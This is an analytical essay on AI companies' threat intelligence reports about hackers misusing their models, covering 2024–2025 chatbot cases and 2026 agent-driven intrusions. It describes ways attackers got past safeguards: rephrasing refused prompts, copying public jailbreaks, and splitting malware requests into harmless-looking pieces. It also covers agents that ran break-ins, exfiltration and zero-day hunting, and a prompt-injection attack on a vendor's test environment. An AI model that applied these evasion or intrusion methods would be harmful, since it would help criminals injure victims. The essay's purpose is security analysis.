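# AI developers' threat intelligence reports as evidence of offensive cyber capability

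## What AI companies can see of attacks made with their models

A threat intelligence report is a published account of malicious activity that an organisation has detected, with its evidence and its view of who was responsible. Security firms have issued such reports for many years, mostly about what they found on hacked customers' computers. Since 2024, the companies that build large AI models have published their own, about the hackers, fraudsters and propagandists they caught using those models. These reports matter beyond computer security because there is little other public evidence of what AI models do for real attackers. A developer can also test a model's hacking skill in a laboratory, but the reports cover people who had a target and a reason to attack it. The laboratory tests contribute to the developer's capability verdict, the formal conclusion it publishes about how dangerous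 the model's abilities are.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was the first to publish such a report. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), released on 14 February alongside a companion analysis by Microsoft, covered five hacking groups with ties to governments and found that AI gave them only small gains. By October 2025, when it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, including scams and propaganda as well as hacking. Some of its later reports, such as *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), each cover a single propaganda campaign.

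Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers, followed with its first study in January 2025. It updated that study in November 2025 with *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) and has since published roughly every quarter, in February, May, September and November 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published reports in March, August and November 2025. Its next collection, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September and covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

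### One intrusion and the words for its parts

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a break-in at a government technology authority in North Africa. Hackers stole credentials for a VPN appliance, the device staff use to connect from outside, and used them to take over the authority's central account server. They then copied more than 300,000 national identity records, registry data on more than half a million companies, and the authority's credential database.

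The people behind this attack are a *threat actor*, the usual term for a person or group that carries out or attempts malicious activity. The *attack lifecycle* is the whole sequence, from choosing and studying a target to stealing data or causing damage. Moving from the VPN appliance to the account server was *lateral movement*, and copying the records out was *exfiltration*. Some intruders get in through a *zero-day*, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, but Anthropic mentions only stolen credentials in this case.

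Defenders classify the steps of an attack with *ATT&CK*, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. In 2024 Microsoft proposed categories for attackers' use of language models at each step, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance" for research on a target. Investigators also publish *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints, so that others can look for the same attacker.

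*Attribution* is the judgement of who was behind an operation, and investigators usually state how confident they are in it. Anthropic labels this group GTG-20006, and gives a GTG ("Generative Threat Group") number to each threat actor it has observed misusing AI. It describes its attribution as consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are the same.

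GTG-20006 differs from older espionage groups in how much of its work it gave to *agents*, which are AI models that run in a loop, use software tools and choose their next steps with little human input. *Scaffolding* is the software that gives a model its tools and memory and links its steps. One of the group's workflows checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if so, set agents to rebuild it. Whether this use of agents made the group more dangerous depends on *uplift*, which is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than with other available tools.

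### From detection to publication

Some cases begin when a classifier, an automated system trained by the developer, flags signs of misuse in requests to a model. Others begin with an outside tip. In early 2024 Microsoft was already tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups, and it shared what it saw on their infrastructure with OpenAI so that OpenAI could look for misuse on its own platform. Microsoft also announced that it would notify any other AI provider if it found a threat actor using that provider's service. One of Anthropic's 2026 investigations, into a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project on the Wagner mercenary group.

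Investigators then go through the account's history. A single request seldom shows whether a user is malicious, because hackers ask for many of the same things as everyone else. OpenAI describes translating texts, modifying code or creating a website as a "gray zone". One Russian-speaking malware developer in its October 2025 report worked almost entirely inside that zone. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for components one at a time, each with some legitimate use, and probably assembled them elsewhere. The wider pattern was stronger evidence, because the same code kept developing across conversations and accounts. OpenAI also found the people behind the accounts posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. The company uses its own models for part of this review. *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reported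 that they had cut some steps from days to minutes, though the work still took a great deal of human judgement.

To attribute activity, investigators use evidence from the accounts, such as language, working hours, choice of targets and registration details. In one of the October 2025 cases, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages (deceptive emails meant to steal logins or plant malware), which is fairly strong evidence linking the account to the phishing. In another, the Korean language, time zones and themes were all consistent with activity that the security firm Trellix had tied to North Korea, but OpenAI said it could not make the attribution independently.

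The company bans the accounts, adjusts its detection and shares indicators with other firms. It may also warn the victims. Anthropic warned victims, authorities and industry partners after it banned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. These measures do not provide full coverage, and OpenAI conceded in its first report that it would not stop every instance of misuse.

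AI companies publish only a selection of the misuse they find. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has identified, and says they are not typical, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations Anthropic describes, but its staff picked those cases for being remarkable. Even a count of every account a company has banned would leave out the people it didn't catch.

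### What each company can see

A developer sees what passes through its own service: the prompts, the model's outputs and, when the model works as an agent, its tool calls. A tool call is the model's request to run a command or open a file, and the result normally comes back to the model through the same service. The developer therefore sees more of an attack when the attacker has a hosted agent carry out more of it. The Russian-speaking malware developer took code from ChatGPT, and OpenAI noted that its models had not run any of the tooling and that it could not verify what happened off its platform. GTG-20006 had Claude run commands against victims' systems and organise the stolen data, which is presumably why Anthropic can describe the break-ins in such detail.

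Readers still have to treat logs with some care because they include the attackers' own claims, which may be false. For example, Anthropic reports that ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but it does not confirm that they could.

OpenAI wrote in its October 2024 report, in a passage CyberScoop quoted, that threat actors mostly used its models at an intermediate stage, after they had acquired internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they released finished malware or posts. A developer can therefore catch preparations that no victim would notice, then lose sight of the operation when it starts. Anthropic likewise says that it cannot see propaganda campaigns once they go live and relies on outside research and reporting for the rest.

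A developer also cannot see what attackers do with other companies' models. A group of Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT about automating their phishing further with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warns that threat actors may use different models at different points of one operation. If an attacker runs a downloadable model on private hardware, no developer has a log of the activity.

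Attackers can also hide inside a service that does keep logs. Anthropic found that one hacktivist, a politically motivated hacker, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The hacker rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with that of the rightful owners. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described threat actors who register accounts automatically, cycle through them and reach the models through intermediary software.

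Google has a wider set of sources. It owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call in after a break-in, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) is based on more than 500,000 hours of these investigations in 2025. Google Cloud also lists among its sources malware data from VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, and attacks on Google's own infrastructure. Google also has the logs of Gemini, its AI model. These sources let Google find AI use that no developer reported. In May 2026 it described a zero-day exploit from a criminal group. It believed with high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and write the exploit, though probably not Gemini.

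Investigators working from that end can't see the conversation with the model. Google had to infer a model's involvement from the style of a script. If the North African authority had called in Mandiant, investigators could have examined the VPN appliance, the account server and the traces of copying, and still might have found no sign that a model had typed any of the commands. Anthropic had the conversation but not the evidence from the victim's systems. Few published cases combine both kinds of evidence, so readers usually have to ask which kind a report relies on.

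### What follows from a case, and from the lack of one

A confirmed case establishes the minimum that a model can contribute to an attack. If agents built on Claude helped to take hundreds of gigabytes of data out of victims' systems, then models of that generation can do at least that much, whatever they score in laboratory tests. But that minimum applies to the model combined with the scaffolding and the skilled operators in that case. GTG-20006 supplied custom malware and people who chose the targets and refined the workflows, so the case does not show that Claude could have done the same for a novice.

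Attacks recorded in a company's logs can establish a minimum level of capability, but not the maximum. The attackers may have used the model poorly, or its safeguards may have refused the most useful requests. A newer model may also do better than the one in the logs.

The absence of reported cases is much weaker evidence than a reported case. Attackers may have gone undetected, they may be slow to adopt AI, or they may be using another model. Let *d* be the chance that a company detects and publishes any given operation of some type, and suppose *N* such operations occur independently. The chance that it reports none of them is (1 − *d*)^*N*. With invented but not absurd numbers, a 5% chance of detection and publication and 20 operations, that is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Shared blind spots raise this chance. If all 20 groups run a downloaded model on their own machines, the model's developer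 can't detect any of them through its logs, however many there are.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which it distinguishes from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in its case studies. It says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce the model's ability to do harm, and these may well explain the finding. But attackers may also have lacked access, not tried to use the models, or escaped notice. The finding is almost no evidence of how well the models could hack without safeguards. Concluding that they cannot carry out attacks requires assuming that, if they could, someone would have tried, succeeded and been detected.

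According to CyberInsider, Google's team said in September 2026 that it had not observed threat actors running fully autonomous systems that find zero-days and exploit them against real targets. Google draws on incident response and hacker tracking as well as data from its own platform, so its statement is stronger evidence than the same statement from a company with only its own logs. Even so, a victim's machines would show the exploit but not necessarily the system that found it.

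Changes in the number of published cases over time need the same caution, because a rise can come from more misuse, better classifiers, or a company's decision to publish more.

### Four questions to keep apart

Much of the disagreement over these reports comes from treating several questions as one. The simplest question is whether the attacker used AI at all. A developer can answer this for its own model from its logs, but the logs do not show that AI was used in every part of the operation. In the Korean-language case, OpenAI had the operators' conversations about malware development but found no evidence that ChatGPT had produced the malicious programs that Trellix had described.

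Not every case of AI misuse is evidence of a successful attack. In the North African case, the attackers stole data. In Google's September 2026 report, a China-linked group tried to build a framework for an agent that could study and probe a target unaided, but got no further.

The companies use different tests for uplift, meaning whether the model added anything over ordinary tools. In 2025, OpenAI usually asked whether a model gave attackers novel capabilities that they could not have got from public sources, and concluded that it did not. Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth, so it counts an attacker who does familiar things much faster as having gained. The two companies could therefore examine the same operation and report "no novel capability" and "substantial uplift" without contradicting each other. Neither has a control group. Nobody reran the North African intrusion without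 Claude, for example, and Anthropic's statement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert estimate.

Finally, an attack can use a method that defenders have not seen before, though the companies have mostly reported no such attacks. Microsoft said in February 2024 that it had not seen any particularly novel AI-enabled techniques, and Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of its cyber cases depended on an entirely novel technique. Anthropic also wrote that the economics of attack had changed, with breaches finished in two to three hours and single operators handling dozens of victims. Defenders who hear only that the methods are familiar may prepare for the right techniques but underestimate how quickly they need to respond.

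## Reviews of state hackers' accounts: small gains in productivity

For OpenAI's early hacking cases and Google's first large study, investigators mostly started from hacking groups they already knew about, most of which worked for governments, then found the groups' accounts and read what they had asked a chatbot. Between February 2024 and October 2025, investigators repeatedly found hackers using AI for research, translation and routine code, but none who had gained a new ability from it. These findings are fairly good evidence of what chatbots did for state hackers in those years, but much weaker evidence of how much AI can help attackers in general, because the companies mostly asked whether AI gave hackers new abilities and seldom asked how much time it saved them.

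### Five groups that Microsoft already knew

The February 2024 review began with activity Microsoft had seen on the hackers' infrastructure, which led OpenAI to their accounts. The attribution is stronger than in many later cases because Microsoft had tied the groups to states before anyone read their chats. The groups' names come from Microsoft.

| Group | Link to a state | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
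| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Explanations of satellite protocols and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Names of defence experts and think tanks; explanations of known software flaws; text probably meant for phishing |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails; app and web code; ways for malware to avoid detection |
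| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translations |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translations of technical papers; public information on intelligence agencies; fixes for coding errors |

Many of these requests would look ordinary from anyone else. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to searches of the public internet and thought the group was still working out whether language models were a useful source of information. Other requests were more closely tied to attacks. Crimson Sandstorm generated one phishing email that claimed to come from an international development agency and another that tried to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. Charcoal Typhoon looked for the kind of commands an intruder needs after breaking in. When Salmon Typhoon asked for code with a possible malicious purpose, the model declined.

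OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cybersecurity tasks. Microsoft found no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring closely. It said it was publishing the cases to expose early, incremental moves by well-known groups. It chose the five profiles as a sample of techniques that defenders should learn to track, so they don't show how many groups were using AI or how heavily.

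This way of finding accounts may also over-represent casual use. It finds a group only when the group connects to the chatbot through infrastructure that Microsoft has already linked to that group. Hackers who used a model for sensitive work had good reason to connect through other infrastructure.

### The same verdict on three more groups

OpenAI found the three hacking groups in its October 2024 report through tips. One tip, in May 2024, warned that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, was sending phishing emails to OpenAI employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached malware that would have given the group control of the employee's computer. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails. Investigators then traced the infrastructure behind the campaign and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it. Their users had asked about known software flaws,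 ways to exploit a car manufacturer's systems, and attachment names that would get past filters.

CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reporting links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacks the controllers that run water systems, factories and power equipment. Its attacks in late 2023 included a break-in at a water authority in Pennsylvania and a two-day disruption of water services in County Mayo, Ireland. The group asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial devices, lists of equipment common in Jordan and help with scripts. OpenAI observed that attackers would once have looked up much of this with a search engine.

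The third group, the Iranian STORM-0817, was debugging Android surveillance malware that OpenAI called relatively rudimentary. It was also building a tool to collect details of people's Instagram followers, and seems to have tested it on an Iranian journalist critical of the government.

OpenAI wrote that SweetSpecter had gained no capabilities it could not have got from public resources. For the two Iranian groups, it repeated its first report's assessment of "limited, incremental capabilities". More broadly, it said it had seen no meaningful breakthroughs in attackers' ability to create substantially new malware.

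The CyberAv3ngers case shows that a verdict of "nothing new" can reveal little about danger. According to OpenAI, the group's campaigns often exploit weak or default passwords and well-documented flaws. Such a group can cut off a town's water without new capabilities, and it could benefit from anything that helps it find familiar weaknesses faster. OpenAI does not connect the 2023 attacks to ChatGPT. The help it describes may have saved the group very little time, but the lack of new capabilities doesn't establish that.

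STORM-0817 also exposed its work to OpenAI by pasting unfinished code into ChatGPT. The code showed what its malware could collect, how it was setting up its control server, and which web domain it was using for tests. OpenAI shared technical indicators with other companies while parts of the system were not yet fully operational. Any estimate of how much a hosted chatbot helps an attacker should count this exposure against the benefit.

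### Google's search across more than 20 countries

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers far more groups. Google matched the technical signals it uses to track government-backed hackers with activity on its platforms. Analysts, with help from language models, then reviewed the prompts these hackers typed into the web version of Gemini.

State hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Google's Gemini. Google counted over 20 groups backed by China, over 10 by Iran, nine by North Korea and three by Russia. But the Iranian groups used it most, and APT42 alone accounted for more than 30% of the Iranian hackers' use. APT42 researched defence experts and organisations, wrote and translated phishing material, and asked about publicly known vulnerabilities.

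Google thought the Chinese groups' questions resembled those of an IT administrator trying to automate routine work. Several were about getting deeper into a network after a break-in, for example by silently installing an add-on for email software on every computer. North Korean groups drafted cover letters and asked about salaries, probably to support the country's scheme of placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. The reviews contain little direct evidence of how good the model was, but one North Korean group repeatedly asked for webcam-recording code, which Google took as a possible sign of frustration with the answers.

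Russian groups used Gemini little, and mostly for tasks that looked harmless. Google did not know why they used it so little, but suggested that they might be avoiding Western platforms that could monitor them, using Russian tools, running models on their own machines, or preferring another Western model. Only in the last case could another developer have seen their work. Their low use of Gemini is therefore almost no evidence of how much Russian hackers were using AI.

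Attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards were few and crude. Hackers rephrased a refused request or sent it again. Some copied jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions) from public websites and added a line asking for malware. In one case, Gemini wrote harmless conversion code but refused a follow-up request. In another, a hacker asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic and left when Gemini refused. When hackers wanted help abusing Google's own products, such as Gmail and Chrome, Gemini gave them nothing that Google thought they could plausibly use in an attack.

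Google concluded that hackers were becoming more productive, with generative AI letting them "move faster and at higher volume", but were not yet developing novel capabilities. It compared AI's use to skilled hackers with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two widely used toolkits for breaking into networks. It thought less skilled hackers could use AI to learn and to build tools more quickly. This conclusion is less dismissive than "no novel capabilities" suggests, because most people in security consider Metasploit important.

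Google also credited Gemini's safeguards with holding back content that would have made the hackers more capable. So its findings apply to a model with its safeguards in place, used by people who made little effort to get around them. The findings can't show how much the same model would have helped a hacker who found a working jailbreak.

### Faster malware development in 2025

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (June 2025) describes a more careful user, a Russian-speaking malware developer with no stated link to a government. The developer hid Windows malware in a fake version of a popular aiming aid for video games. They signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it. OpenAI's abuse detection still caught the pattern, and OpenAI worked with the hosting provider to take down the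 fake tool.

The malware could steal passwords, take remote control of a machine and hide from security software. OpenAI called these features "not particularly novel" and judged that the developer was trying to work faster. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal and the malware was probably in use, but OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely.

The same month, OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) described accounts that used infrastructure related to two hacking groups publicly attributed to China. The users modified scanning scripts, wrote a password-guessing tool and collected public information on US Special Operations Command and satellite communications. They also asked how to set up models such as DeepSeek on their own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor their use. OpenAI again found no novel capabilities.

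One of these users was researching a more ambitious use of a model, in which software would give it the results of a network scan, run the commands it proposed, and feed the output back so that it could propose more. Such software turns a chatbot into a simple agent. OpenAI listed the research among the group's other activities and did not report whether the user got it to work. OpenAI's assessment covered what the group had gained so far, but the plan was probably a better guide to what attackers would try next.

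In October 2025, OpenAI found that the people it had banned were building AI into their existing workflows rather than designing new ones around it. It reported three hacking cases and found no new tactics or offensive capabilities in any of them.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes the gains more fully in one of these cases, the Chinese-language accounts that had asked about DeepSeek. The accounts overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity track, and they targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. Their users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and adjusted the tone and vocabulary for each region. They also worked on malware that resembled programs the two firms had already described.

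OpenAI thought the users were technically competent but unsophisticated. They discussed details of an encryption method and then used a fixed key, and they left implausible contact details in their email signatures. OpenAI's models could still help them make fewer language errors, write routine code faster and fix failures more quickly. OpenAI called these gains "incremental efficiency" but did not estimate how many hours the users saved or how many more people they could target.

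### OpenAI's later reports cover scams and propaganda

OpenAI's finding held in each of these hacking cases through October 2025. Its 2026 threat reports cover other kinds of misuse, so they provide no evidence for or against the finding.

OpenAI's full February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), contains three sets of scam cases, four influence operations and one case it calls "virtual targeting". One influence operation is titled "Cyber Special Operations", but it concerned a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to plan propaganda against Japan's prime minister and to harass dissidents. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two more Chinese propaganda campaigns, one about data centres and electricity prices and the other about tariffs.

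The disclosures of late summer and autumn followed the same pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers a fraud network in Cambodia that OpenAI exposed in August. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, describes another August case, in which Russian users promoted a dubious think tank. At the end of September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped what The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) called a huge attack on ChatGPT. The operators used more than 15,000 accounts to collect the model's answers and try to copy it, and were not breaking into anyone's network. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers Russian and Iranian propaganda.

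The missing hacking cases are weak evidence that hacking with ChatGPT had stopped or stayed trivial, since OpenAI may have kept cases private or chosen to concentrate on propaganda. OpenAI was paying close attention to what its models could do. Its security news page, *Security*, lists nine posts from August and September 2026. None of the titles announces a case of hackers misusing ChatGPT, but one mentions a response to "the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities" and another mentions critical capabilities and safeguards for OpenAI's Astra model.

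Anyone who quotes OpenAI's "no novel capabilities" today is therefore quoting a judgement about activity from 2025 or earlier.

### Novelty and uplift

A model will rarely pass OpenAI's usual test of giving hackers something they could not have found in public sources, because security researchers have published descriptions of most attack techniques. A model could write an entire working malware program from documented methods, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had added nothing novel. The ScopeCreep case came close to this, as the developer kept asking for more features and ended up with malware that was probably infecting people's computers.

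The test is still useful because defenders will need new defences if models start to invent techniques. From 2024 to 2025, these reviews gave them no reason to think that models were doing so. State hackers are also professionals, and many could already write the scripts they asked for, so the help may have saved them only minutes.

Uplift depends on how much of the work a model speeds up, as well as by how much. Suppose that AI helps with a share *s* of an operation's working time and makes that share *k* times faster. The whole operation then becomes faster by a factor of

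1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

By Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the share of time that part takes. If a model makes writing emails and scripts ten times faster, but that work takes up only a fifth of the operation, the hackers finish about 1.2 times as fast. If the model helps with nine tenths of the work, they finish more than five times as fast. These numbers are invented, and none of the reviews measured the speedup or the share of work affected. But the law explains why the gains in the chatbot cases could plausibly have been small, and why they could become large without anyone inventing a new technique. It doesn't account for quality, though, and a phishing email in fluent Japanese may fool more people than a clumsy one, however long each took to write.

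OpenAI had seen suspected North Korean IT workers use ChatGPT to invent employment histories by hand. By June 2025 they were trying to generate CVs automatically to match particular job advertisements. Inventing employment histories is a familiar kind of fraud, but a group that automates it can apply for many more jobs. OpenAI said it could not independently assess whether the scheme was succeeding.

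The same problem affects most of the hacking cases. When OpenAI and Google call the gains small, they are mainly judging what the hackers asked for, not what they did with the answers. The evidence for "no novel capability" is better than the evidence for "little uplift", because a reviewer can recognise a familiar technique in a chat log but would need data from outside the log to know how much time the model saved.

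### Did the expert tests confirm the reviews?

OpenAI also supported its February 2024 conclusion with tests done before the review, in which outside cybersecurity experts played the part of attackers using GPT-4, its leading model at the time. The experts found that GPT-4 offered only limited, incremental help beyond public tools that did not use AI. OpenAI said the five groups' activities were consistent with this finding.

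The two findings support each other somewhat because they came from different people. The experts were trying to find out what GPT-4 could do, while the hackers had their own targets and didn't know that anyone would study their chats.

But OpenAI took part in both the model tests and the account reviews, and wrote both conclusions. Its October 2024 report stated its findings on CyberAv3ngers and STORM-0817 in almost the same words as the earlier GPT-4 test result. The report also described the cases as consistent with OpenAI's assessment that a newer model, GPT-4o, had not materially advanced the exploitation of real software flaws. An investigator who already knows the test result may well interpret an ambiguous chat log as further support for it.

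The bigger weakness is that the accounts could hardly have contradicted the tests. If GPT-4 had been much better at hacking than the experts thought, Forest Blizzard might still have asked about radar and Salmon Typhoon might still have asked for translations, because both groups were only exploring a new tool. If the chats were about as likely with a strong model as with a weak one, they provide little evidence of how strong GPT-4 was. It would have been more informative if a hacker had given the model a hard task and received a poor answer rather than a refusal. The closest example is the North Korean group's repeated requests for webcam code, but those were made to Gemini, not GPT-4.

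Google's study corroborates OpenAI's reviews better than the GPT-4 tests do, because it examined the use of another company's model by many more groups and reached a similar conclusion. But it shares some of the reviews' limits, since Google also started from groups it knew, studied a chatbot with safeguards and looked for novel techniques.

### Chatbots before agents

In nearly all of these cases, the hacker asked the model a question, copied the answer, ran the code somewhere else and came back with an error message. Google examined only the web version of Gemini. The Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report, whose case is separate from ScopeCreep, likewise took code from ChatGPT but did not have ChatGPT run any tools. This keeps *s* in the formula above low, because however quickly a chatbot writes a script, someone still has to study the network, run the commands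 and sort through the stolen files.

An agent can take over much of that work, as the hacker who was researching a scan-and-command loop in 2025 had evidently realized. The reviews therefore provide little evidence about agents, even those built on the same models. In January, Google had concluded only that current models "on their own" were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and it expected attackers to change as agents and new models appeared. By November, Google (2025) was reporting that attackers no longer used AI just for productivity gains.

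## The intrusion cases published in September 2026

The hackers in the early account reviews mostly copied answers from a chatbot and did the rest of the work themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that handed much of the work to Claude. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

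In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It described five unconnected intrusion operations, all run on models weaker than the company's strongest. The cases are good evidence that agents can do most of the work in a real break-in once a motivated person has set them up, but much weaker evidence of how the same people would have done without AI, or of what a complete beginner could do with it.

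| Group | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Organisations targeted | Organisations entered or robbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage operators | More than 20 | At least eight in one email campaign alone |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | No total given | Several directly, and many more through two software suppliers |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha | About 50 | Three described |
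| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in one campaign | One AI vendor and at least one earlier victim |

Not every organisation counted as a target became a victim. For GTG-20006, Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. Only the hacktivist's case has a usable success rate, about a third.

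### Russian espionage on reusable instructions

GTG-20006, the group that stole from the North African technology authority, was mainly interested in Ukraine. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-component makers and stole the complete development kit for a drone's computer-vision system. It then spent several days reverse-engineering the kit, and learned the system's design, parts list and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product.

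The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that tried to infect their phones and computers. Microsoft had already described these hotel attacks. It also thought that AI had helped with a significant part of the group's operations, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026). The group took WhatsApp conversations or live security camera feeds from other victims. In the email campaign, it took messages from a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, among others.

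People chose each target and otherwise stepped in mainly to revise the "skills" (reusable instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code) that drove the group's workflows. Claude researched targets, set up the phishing sites, ran commands inside victims' networks, collected passwords and sorted what the group had stolen. Anthropic also found scheduled jobs that ran without human involvement, renewing stolen access tokens (digital passes that keep a user logged in) and copying victims' cloud storage.

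### Thefts that began with leaked credentials

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates usually started with a working password or key. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million different Android apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left in the code. The operator used a second automated search to steal access tokens for GitHub, where programmers store code. Most of this operator's confirmed breaches began with a credential or token from these two searches.

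Once inside a network, the affiliates often gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving a certain kind of data, and let it study the system, write scripts and keep trying until it succeeded. Anthropic thinks many of them did not understand the networks they had broken into. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic does not say that they copied the records.

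The affiliates did some of their widest damage through software suppliers. One broke into a supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. In another supplier breach, the attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations with more limited help from Claude, which explained how the supplier's login system worked and built tools for copying data in bulk.

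The hacktivist, GTG-50029, acted alone in the spring of 2026 and targeted European political parties, media, think tanks and their software providers. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, some listing people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. They also took a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications that included data on minors. Sub-agents did the reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked one another's findings.

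The hacktivist then built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, including national health identifiers. They published the results on the dark web, where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name. Much of the harm came from ordinary software engineering, which made the stolen records far easier to use against people. A laboratory test of hacking skill would not measure a model's ability to build a good search engine.

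GTG-50020 had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data. It then turned to AI companies. It obtained one AI vendor's API keys for several AI providers by planting malicious instructions in the vendor's automated testing environment, then used the keys to run further attacks at the vendor's expense.

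Over about four days, the group tried similar techniques on roughly 30 AI companies. Anthropic does not say how many the group breached. The operators set the limits for each target, and agents then searched for weaknesses and retested whatever they found. A separate system attacked web applications, including ones in live use, without supervision. The group's stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

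### An automated search for software flaws

GTG-10007 put more of its effort into finding new ways to break in. Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates studying computing and communications at a university in Hunan, China. The group used Claude to study security products and network appliances, the devices that connect and protect an organisation's computers, and the research continued while the operators were away. Agents examined the products' code, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on laboratory copies, revising them until they worked.

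This uncovered several previously unknown flaws in one major security product and produced working exploits for several families of appliances. The group confirmed the flaws in its own laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, but some may not be real, because an AI model can produce convincing descriptions of flaws that do not exist. Anthropic does not name the products or report that their makers confirmed the flaws.

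The group's break-ins were less impressive than its research. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company and got into a retailer's live systems. It also took names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. A lead agent assigned reconnaissance and work inside networks to many subagents, and saved records let each session continue from the last. The operators mostly built tools and read results, but they also took part in some intrusions.

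Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but does not say which government, if any, it served. The automated workflows searched for targets worldwide, but the operators did hands-on work only against victims in China. That makes the group's purpose hard to judge, and two students with laboratory access and an interest in security could have had several reasons for doing this work.

### Speed, scale and depth

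Anthropic judges uplift by how fast attackers worked, how many targets they could handle, and how deeply they could get into a system or understand what they found there. It sets no unit or threshold for any of these.

The cases include plausible examples of each. GTG-20006's agents could rebuild malware as soon as a security product recognised it, which is a gain in speed. A lone hacktivist pursued 42 organisations. The days spent on the drone system are probably the best example of depth, because the group learned things about the product that were not explicit in the stolen files.

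Anthropic offers no measured comparison with work done without AI, only its investigators' estimate of the staff such campaigns used to need. The estimate may well be right, since the investigators read the logs and know the field, but it doesn't show whether Claude made an operation twice as fast or twenty times as fast.

Some of the most striking figures are poor measures of what the model added. Copying 2,100 sets of tokens in 34 hours is about one set a minute, which an ordinary script could manage. The operator who searched 1.8 million apps used TruffleHog, an existing program for finding leaked credentials. Claude probably contributed by building such systems quickly and adapting them to each victim.

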